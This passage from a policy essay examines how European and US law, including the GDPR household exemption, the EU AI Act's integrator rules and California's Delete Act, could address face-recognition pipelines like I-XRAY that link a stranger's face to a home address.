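| Keeps coming back, or sends threats | Stalking, with the required intent | A crime under most national laws |
| Posts her address online | Illegal in some states, with the required intent | Data protection law applies |

In most of the United States, the law does not apply until the fourth row of the table. By then the stalker knows where his victim lives, and she can't undo that. Amy Boyer's killer had bought the address of her workplace from an internet investigator, and a stalking law that required repeated acts might not have applied to him before the day he drove there.

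The main advantage of European law is that it can apply at the second row. Whether it does depends on an exemption that lawmakers wrote for things like diaries and address books.

### Europe's household exemption

The Irish Data Protection Commission explains in *What is the household exemption?* that the GDPR's exemption for personal and household activity covers data people keep for recreation, as long as they don't use it commercially or make it public.

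The EU's Court of Justice has read the exemption narrowly in three cases. In 2003 it held that the exemption didn't cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a website, because anyone on the internet could read them. In 2019 it ruled the same way on Sergejs Buivids, who had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and posted the video on YouTube.

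After someone broke his windows, František Ryneš put a camera on his house that also filmed the street. He gave the recording to the police but published nothing online. According to Helbing's summary in *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*, the EU Court of Justice held that surveillance falls outside the household exemption in EU data protection law if it films a public space, even partly.

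On September 10, 2026, Hamburg's data protection authority, which is responsible for Meta in Germany, applied these cases to smart glasses. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) reports that the authority compared a commuter who has an AI assistant analyze strangers to someone operating a body camera. It treats the wearer as a data controller, the party legally responsible for deciding why and how to process the data. A wearer who relied on consent would have to tell bystanders before recording them, for example by announcing it or wearing a sign. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) reports the authority's conclusion that wearers "generally" may not record people outside their close family and friends.

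The authority accepted that visually impaired wearers' need to find their way around could sometimes outweigh a bystander's interests. Unlike a ban on the glasses, a rule about use can make this distinction.

The German law firm Noerr disagrees with the authority's reading. It argues in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* that *Ryneš* concerned a fixed camera that filmed continuously, and that the exemption depends on why a person films rather than where. A parent who films a school performance with glasses is doing the same thing as one who films it with a phone. Sweden's regulator also treats the two devices alike and says that filming in public is generally allowed.

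Noerr is more convincing about the parent, but its argument doesn't help someone who uses a system like I-XRAY. The firm accepts that "targeted recordings of individuals" fall outside what society tolerates, whatever the device. Someone who photographs a stranger to find her home would probably lose the exemption on either reading. The photographer would then need her explicit consent, or another narrow exception under the GDPR, to identify her from her face.

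Punishing the use is still mostly theoretical. Nobody seems to have reported a fine against a wearer for identifying a stranger. Regulators in Norway and France have instead asked wearers to behave considerately, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

The Hamburg report may have more effect on Meta, which, unlike most wearers, is easy to find. The authority says that if a wearer leaves on the setting that lets Meta train its AI on their recordings, the household exemption no longer applies and Meta shares legal responsibility for the bystanders' data.

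### Live face recognition by European police

The GDPR doesn't govern police investigations, so the EU's AI Act has a separate rule for them. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification, including live face recognition, in publicly accessible spaces. The ban also covers privately owned places open to the public, and police can't avoid it by adding a short delay.

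There are three exceptions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*:

- Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
- They may act on a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- They may look for a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

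Each of these exceptions applies only in a member state that has passed a law adopting it. The police must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the police must notify two regulators of each use.

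The Act covers work done by the police "or on their behalf," but not a shop that looks for thieves for its own purposes. Project NOLA, the private network in New Orleans, would be a hard case under this wording because its owner chose the list of wanted people himself, but the network sent its alerts to the police.

Italy has used the exceptions. In July 2026 the European Commission publicly warned the government over a draft decree on police face recognition (Eunews, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, 2026). The cabinet approved an amended version on August 4 (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). The decree requires checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, forbids a permanent biometric archive, and requires the police to delete images after seven days (il Giornale, *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale*, 2026).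 By October 1 Italy had switched on live face recognition (McConvey, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, 2026).

The Commission's warning is the clearest sign so far that the AI Act's limits affect what governments do. The warning worked because the government had to publish a decree, but a system that nobody announces is harder to stop. IrpiMedia found that cameras at Rome's Olympic Stadium took seven photos of each person who entered, for a face recognition system that ran from 2021 without a law to govern it. The Interior Ministry managed the system, and Italy's data protection authority did not secure its suspension until May 2025.

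Formal enforcement against police has been rare. The Future of Privacy Forum says earlier data protection cases on this subject were all against private companies, mainly Clearview.

The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded images, which the Act treats more leniently, as Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains. For someone at a protest, it may make little difference whether software identifies them live or from a recording the next day.

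### Warrants and corroboration in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's approval step, but a few states require something like it. Washington generally requires a warrant to use facial recognition to identify people live or track them continuously. Montana requires one for most police face searches, and its law goes further than the EU's ban by covering searches of recorded images.

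Other rules apply after the search. Under Maryland's 2024 law, a face match can support probable cause only if police also have independent evidence. Detroit agreed to a stricter rule that year when it settled with Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested. Its police may not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo lineup.

Approval and corroboration prevent different mistakes. A judge who approves searches can stop police from scanning a crowd for a shoplifter, but can't tell whether the software will identify the right person. Requiring corroboration protects people who resemble the suspect, but doesn't limit whom police can search for. The EU's two-person check resembles corroboration but is weaker than Detroit's rule, because two trained people can both mistake the same lookalike for the suspect.

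### Why nobody notices

All of these rules depend on someone finding out about the search. In March 2023 Austrian police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and compared his face with more than 600,000 others in a database. They opened a criminal investigation and later dropped it. He learned about the search only because he used his legal right to ask what data the police held about him.

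In July 2026 Austria's data protection authority ruled the search unlawful. The police had relied on a provision that was written for fingerprint records and does not mention face recognition. In *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, epicenter.works, the digital rights group that represented him, argues that every search the police had based on that provision since 2020 was also unlawful. So police used the technology for six years without a proper legal basis, and this was established only because one man was curious and waited three years.

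A private person's search is even harder to notice. The Hamburg investigators found that the recording light on Meta's glasses is nearly invisible in sunlight. On the second-generation model, the light doesn't come on when the wearer asks the AI assistant about the surroundings. Some stickers hide the light without triggering the safeguard meant to disable the camera.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Smart glasses* (2026) points out that people who don't know a device has recorded them won't use their rights to see or erase the data. It mentions a proposal that small devices broadcast a detectable signal. The signal would help people who carried a detector, but it wouldn't tell them whether anyone had searched for their face.

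The companies involved are in no better position, because each sees only its own step. The table shows what their records of an I-XRAY search might contain, depending on what they keep.

| Service | What it might record | What it wouldn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | A live video from the wearer's account | That software was taking screenshots |
| PimEyes | The uploaded face and the account | Whether the person consented |
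| Language model provider | Text from web pages and a request for a name | Whose face led to those pages |
| FastPeopleSearch | A visitor looking up a name | That the search began with a face |

A detective who already had a suspect could collect all four records and reconstruct the search. Without a suspect, none of the records looks like a crime, so logs are much more useful for proving a case than for starting one.

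This makes it hard to deter people with fines. Suppose a law fined people $10,000 for identifying a stranger, and the authorities caught one search in 20,000. The expected fine would be 50 cents per search. Raising that to $30, about the price of a month on PimEyes, would require a $600,000 fine, and few courts would impose that on someone who had looked up a fellow passenger.

### Logs, notice and excluded evidence

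Mandatory logs do much more inside an institution. If an auditor checks one police search in 20 at random, an officer who has run 20 illegal searches has a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

that the auditor will look at one or more of them. This assumes that the log is complete and that the auditor can recognize an illegal search. San Francisco's license plate system shows that logs can reveal abuse, since its records exposed searches for immigration enforcement that state law prohibited. They didn't prevent those searches, however, and an officer who asks a friend in another department may leave nothing in his own department's log.

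Notifying the person searched would deal with the problem more directly. American wiretap law already generally requires the government to tell the people named in a wiretap order about it within 90 days after the order ends, though a judge can allow a delay. Under a similar rule for face searches, the Viennese protester would have learned what had happened without having to ask. The rule would be harder to apply to the lookalikes in a list of results, since police would have to identify innocent people to notify them.

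A law could also require private face search companies to let people register their own faces and receive an alert when someone searches for them. That would warn a stalking victim, perhaps before the stalker arrived. But she would have to register with every such company and trust each one with her faceprint.

Excluding evidence gives police a reason to obey the law, because an illegal search could lose them the case. It does nothing to stop stalkers, who don't need evidence for a trial, and does little for people police search for but never charge. Researchers have argued for decades about how much the threat of exclusion changes police behavior in general, and nobody appears to have measured its effect on face searches.

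The most useful evidence on any of these remedies is the steep drop in Detroit's face searches between 2023 and 2025. The settlement with Williams came between those dates and probably explains much of the drop. So few searches can't produce many wrongful arrests, even if the remaining searches were no more accurate. But detectives may also have given up searches that would have found the right person.

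### Whom a use rule binds

Rules on use bind police departments, hospitals and retail chains better than they bind individuals. An institution has employees who can report it, records a court can demand, and money or powers it does not want to lose. Police in several American cities evaded their rules, but reporters could prove it from the officers' emails.

The individuals caught by these rules are mostly those who publish. Nicolaus describes two cases in Germany in which people wearing smart glasses allegedly filmed women in secret, one by a lake in Hamburg and one at Munich's Oktoberfest, and notes that such recordings end up on Instagram, Facebook and TikTok. A victim or her friends may find the video there. Publication also removes the household exemption, so European law is clearest in the cases that are easiest to find. In the United States, the Take It Down Act likewise applies to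 people who publish intimate images.

Use rules can also work where someone is watching. In February 2026 a Los Angeles judge threatened to hold Mark Zuckerberg's team in contempt for wearing Meta glasses in her courtroom, according to Riveros Gomez and Spector. Euractiv's *Hambourg s'apprête à interdire les lunettes connectées dans les transports en commun* reports that Hamburg's parliament has backed a ban on smart glasses in public transport, swimming pools and saunas. A pool attendant could enforce that ban, at least against glasses with a recognizable camera, but a bus driver would have more trouble.

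A use rule can also add to the punishment of someone police already suspect. If a woman reports that a man keeps appearing outside her home, police can search his phone and find out how he got her address. But the rule is hard to enforce against a careful stranger who identifies a woman, tells nobody and waits. Until he approaches her, the face search company is probably the only other party that could stop him.

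## Should the law regulate whoever combines the tools?

If the stalker bought his system ready-made, the company that connected the parts could also have stopped him. An integrator rule would give that company duties, such as testing the whole system before selling it and controlling who can use it.

The main argument for regulating the integrator is that it is the first party who can see what the combination does. PimEyes received a photo and the language model received the text of some web pages, but Nguyen and Ardayfio saw a stranger's address appear on a phone, which was the result they had intended. The students could find out what their combination did by trying it on a few people, whereas a supplier would have had to guess which of countless combinations to worry about.

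### What each party can see

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) explains why the developer of a language model often can't prevent this kind of harm. A phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page it links to, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. I-XRAY's request for the name on a web page looked just as ordinary.

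Narayanan and Kapoor want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners. They don't propose an integrator rule, and they call the question of who should be responsible "extremely messy." Cullen argues in a short reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), that some safety measures do belong in the model. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a model should refuse to produce child abuse images and think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is justified despite its drawbacks.

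Integrators also lack information about parts of the supply chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe an "accountability horizon," the point beyond which a company can't see. A company usually knows the suppliers and customers it deals with directly, perhaps those one step further away, and little about anyone else. If it builds on someone else's model, it may not know how the developer trained or tested the model, and the developer may not know what it is building. Often nobody knows enough about both the model and the product to assess the risks.

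This is a serious problem for an employer whose hiring software relies on another company's biased model. It matters less for I-XRAY, because the students could see that their system found people's homes without knowing how PimEyes trained its network.

An integrator who can see the harm may still think it is someone else's job to prevent it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer makes gun barrels, and said he didn't know how to stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun." Another, who assembled translation demos from existing parts, thought the client who put the service into use was ultimately responsible. A tech lead at a virtual reality company, who was much closer to the users, said his firm vetted its customers but he was glad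 to leave dealing with them to the program managers.

The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but one of them shows why it matters that developers know how their software will be used. A client asked an engineer's team for what it called "object tracking." She watched the client's videos and realized that the software would monitor garment workers during 15-hour days. Her team kept delaying the project until the client gave up. An integrator rule would require someone to review similar evidence of the intended use, and would not depend on that person's conscience.

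### The EU's rule for integrators

The EU's AI Act already contains a rule for integrators, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 25* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* on Springlex defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

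The provider of a high-risk system has the heavier duties. It must manage the risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements).

A company can also become the provider of a system that someone else developed. The current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, lists three ways:

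- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The rule about changing a system's purpose matters most for combinations, because every part can start out as low-risk. It also avoids a weakness in the rule about modifications. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company might adapt a high-risk system with prompts instead of retraining the model, then argue that it hadn't substantially modified the system. A company that gives an ordinary chatbot a high-risk purpose can't use that argument, because the rule about purpose applies however little of the technology the company changed.

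The original provider then stops being responsible for that particular system but must help the new provider. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, this help includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

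Under the EU AI Act, companies that supply models, tools, services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Act exempts suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source license, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to keep documentation for companies that build on them (European Commission guidelines, 2025).

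These provisions partly answer an objection that Cobbe and colleagues raised to the draft Act. They argued that it would make customers responsible for how someone else had trained a model, which they could neither check nor change, and that customers would be tempted to pretend they complied. The Act now gives the integrator a right to some of the missing information. But a supplier can remove much of that right by adding one sentence that forbids high-risk uses, and most suppliers have good reason to do so.

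The written agreements might also help regulators. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done relatively little to document which organizations supply which others. A regulator investigating a high-risk system could at least ask its provider for the contracts.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the same regulation that banned nudification apps postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as biometrics, employment and law enforcement, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU fast-tracked the change so that it would take effect before the original deadline.

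### A company that sells I-XRAY

Suppose a company in Berlin starts selling I-XRAY glasses in 2028. It would be the provider under the AI Act because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk. One of the AI Act Service Desk's examples is software that recognizes public figures in a broadcaster's archive, and glasses that recognize strangers on a train would be at least as clear a case.

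PimEyes would have trouble arguing that it sells several harmless products. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, regulators should assess several systems as one under these guidelines if the systems have a combined purpose or jointly influence a decision about someone. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, sees some room to exclude "strictly procedural or preparatory functions" from that assessment, especially if a company puts them into service separately. PimEyes might argue that its links are only preparatory.

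A disclaimer wouldn't help the company much either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. The guidelines aren't binding, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

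The written agreements could be a bigger obstacle than the paperwork. PimEyes allows only personal searches, so it would have to change its terms or refuse to sign. If PimEyes refused, the company combining the tools could look for another face search engine, or build its own index and run into the ban on untargeted scraping. Switching engines after the conformity assessment might count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains.

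The company could in theory complete every step required of a high-risk system and sell the glasses. But under the guidelines, the use of a high-risk system must still comply with other laws, and a wearer would probably need each stranger's explicit consent under the GDPR. Most wearers would be private individuals, who don't count as deployers, so nearly all of the AI Act's duties would fall on the company.

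A company that launched its system before December 2027 would have none of these high-risk duties at first. It might avoid them for longer, because the Act exempts older systems until their designs change significantly.

### The hobbyist

A student in Berlin who builds the same glasses at home and wears them himself is not a deployer. He might still be a provider, because under the Act a person can put a system into service for their own use. But nobody seems to have tested that reading against a hobbyist, and two students seem very unlikely to commission a conformity assessment for a four-day project.

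Even if the rule applied to the student, a regulator would have to find out about the glasses. A company has to advertise, take payments and sign contracts, any of which a regulator could notice, but the student does none of these.

A legislature could require a license to connect a face search to an address lookup. A stalker would ignore that requirement as well as other laws. The people most likely to apply, or to be caught without a license, would be those who publicize their work, such as Nguyen and Ardayfio or a security researcher testing how easily such a system can be built.

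### Published code that nobody operates

Nguyen and Ardayfio kept their code private. If they had posted it, anyone could have run it with their own accounts, and there would have been no company to regulate.

The AI Act applies to some free software, including open-source systems that someone puts on the market as high-risk systems. But a system is on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. The Act would probably not cover a student who posted the code as a hobby, and everyone who downloaded it would be in the same position as the student in Berlin.

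A stricter law could hold whoever publishes the code responsible, but the publisher could easily adapt, for example by leaving the face search engine's web address blank for the user to fill in. In the United States, such a law would also face a First Amendment challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech. Researchers also have good reasons to publish code that could expose people, including to let others check their results.

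### An agent that chooses its own tools

With an AI agent, the user doesn't need to write any code. An agent is a system that can plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal, using outside tools, with little supervision. Someone could upload a photo of a woman and ask who she is and where she lives. The agent might then choose a face search engine, read the results and look up her address, without the user picking the tools or the agent's developer planning the sequence.

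Cobbe and colleagues described something similar in 2023, before agents were common. A program that detects a face might send it to a separate recognition service, whose answer might trigger a third system to raise an alert. The full chain may become visible only after it has produced a result.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the legal distinction between provider and deployer collapses when a deployer takes an openly available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. It also calls an agent's intermediate steps "inherently unforeseeable" for the original developer, which goes too far. A developer can't predict which website an agent will open, but it can easily predict that an agent with a browser will look for names when someone asks it to identify a face.

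In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) are more confident that the Act covers agents. They advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. This is practical for a customer service agent with access to an order database and a refund tool, but no list can be complete for an agent that can open any website. They also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently comply with the Act if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace.

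Nannini and colleagues reported that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Commission's draft guidelines addressed them in May. Under the draft, regulators should treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve "an intended high-risk purpose," as quoted by Enzai, a company that sells AI governance software.

The word "intended" leaves a gap, because a company that sells a general research agent doesn't intend it to identify strangers. To stop companies from relying on this, the draft also treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable and the provider doesn't consistently exclude them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, welcome that clarification. But developers can respond by excluding those uses in every document they publish. If a private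 user then asks such an agent to identify a woman on a train, nobody may have the provider's duties for that chain, because the developer has excluded the use and a private user doesn't count as a deployer.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model developers can't anticipate every risk a particular set of tools creates, so someone has to keep managing them after the agent is in use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

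By those criteria, the best candidate is the company that runs the agent. In I-XRAY, each supplier saw only its own step, but the operator of a hosted agent can see the photo, the searches, the web pages and the address in one record. It can also stop the task before the agent looks up the address. Agents could make regulation easier in this respect, because they move the work of combining tools from an unknown student's laptop to an identifiable company with legal staff.

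A legislature could define the integrator as whoever operates the program that selects and calls the tools, even if nobody planned the sequence. It could require that operator to stop an agent from using a stranger's face to find their home address. Few lawful users would miss this ability, since people who need an address, such as a lawyer delivering court papers, usually have a name already. But enforcing the rule would mean monitoring what people ask their agents to do, and some of those tasks are very private. The rule also wouldn't reach an agent that runs on the user's own computer with a downloaded model.

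### Chokepoints when the integrator is out of reach

If the integrator is anonymous, abroad or a teenager at home, a government can still put pressure on the services that the combination needs. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Measure | How a determined user gets around it | What it costs lawful users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks and account bans | Opens another account or uses someone else's | They give up anonymity, and some lose accounts by mistake |
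| Removal from app stores | Uses a website instead | They lose the whole app, including its harmless features |
| Cutting off payments | Uses a free service or pays in cryptocurrency | They can't pay for lawful services from the same seller |
| Deleting people-search records | Finds a broker that kept the address | They can't find people who asked for deletion |

PimEyes banned the students' accounts only after their project became public. Companies can do better by reviewing an account's whole history. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this is easier than judging single requests, because an account may have made hundreds of them and investigators can take their time. Such a review would probably catch someone who searched for dozens of women, but not someone who searched for only one.

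Cobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing the "know your customer" checks that financial companies use, since AI services typically do little to learn who their customers are or what they want. Victims of nonconsensual pornography are among those with the most to lose from such checks, because they may not want to send an identity document to a face search company to find out where their pictures are.

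In February 2020 Apple disabled Clearview's developer account for distributing its iPhone app through a program meant for a business's own employees. Clearview kept its database and continued selling to police. Removal from app stores would hurt a company selling I-XRAY glasses more, because ordinary buyers expect to install an app on their phones. But it wouldn't have affected the original I-XRAY, which used the PimEyes website.

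Cutting off payments would put pressure on PimEyes, which sells subscriptions, but little on FastPeopleSearch, which makes its money from advertising. Payment firms also have little reason to separate lawful sellers from unlawful ones carefully, since each seller brings them so little revenue. In July 2025, after payment companies raised concerns about some adult games, the online store itch.io hid all of its adult games from search, and developers who had broken no law suddenly lost most of their visibility. A face search company under the same pressure might cut off journalists as well as stalkers.

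California's Delete Act of 2023 deals with the last step of I-XRAY, getting from a name to an address. It created a state website where residents can use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their information. A data broker is a company that sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with, and the state's register lists more than 500 of them. The website opened in January 2026. Brokers had to begin processing requests on August 1 and must check for new ones at least every 45 days.

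The penalty is $200 per request for each day a broker fails to delete the data. A broker that ignored 10,000 requests for 30 days could owe $60 million. Any broker with assets in the United States would probably take that seriously, but like BIPA, the penalty is weaker against a company that is small or hard to find.

The law's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover information a broker lawfully took from government records, which people-search sites rely on heavily. A site could argue that it may keep a home address because the address came from a property register.

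Deletion also has to be nearly complete to work. Suppose 30 sites list someone's address, and each has a 98 percent chance of deleting it properly. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all of them delete it is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

so 45 percent of the people who asked for deletion would still have an address online. An agent that can check 30 sites in a minute would find it. Sign-up figures therefore reveal little about how well the law protects people. A better test would be to search for a sample of those who signed up and count how many addresses remain, and nobody seems to have published one since brokers started deleting in August.

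Even so, the Delete Act restricts lawful users less than the other measures do. Someone looking for a lost relative or checking a landlord can still use a people-search site, and loses access only to the records of people who asked to be left out. The Act also protects against integrators nobody has identified, since a student's program and an AI agent both depend on the address being available. But people have to know about the deletion website and use it before a stranger looks them up.
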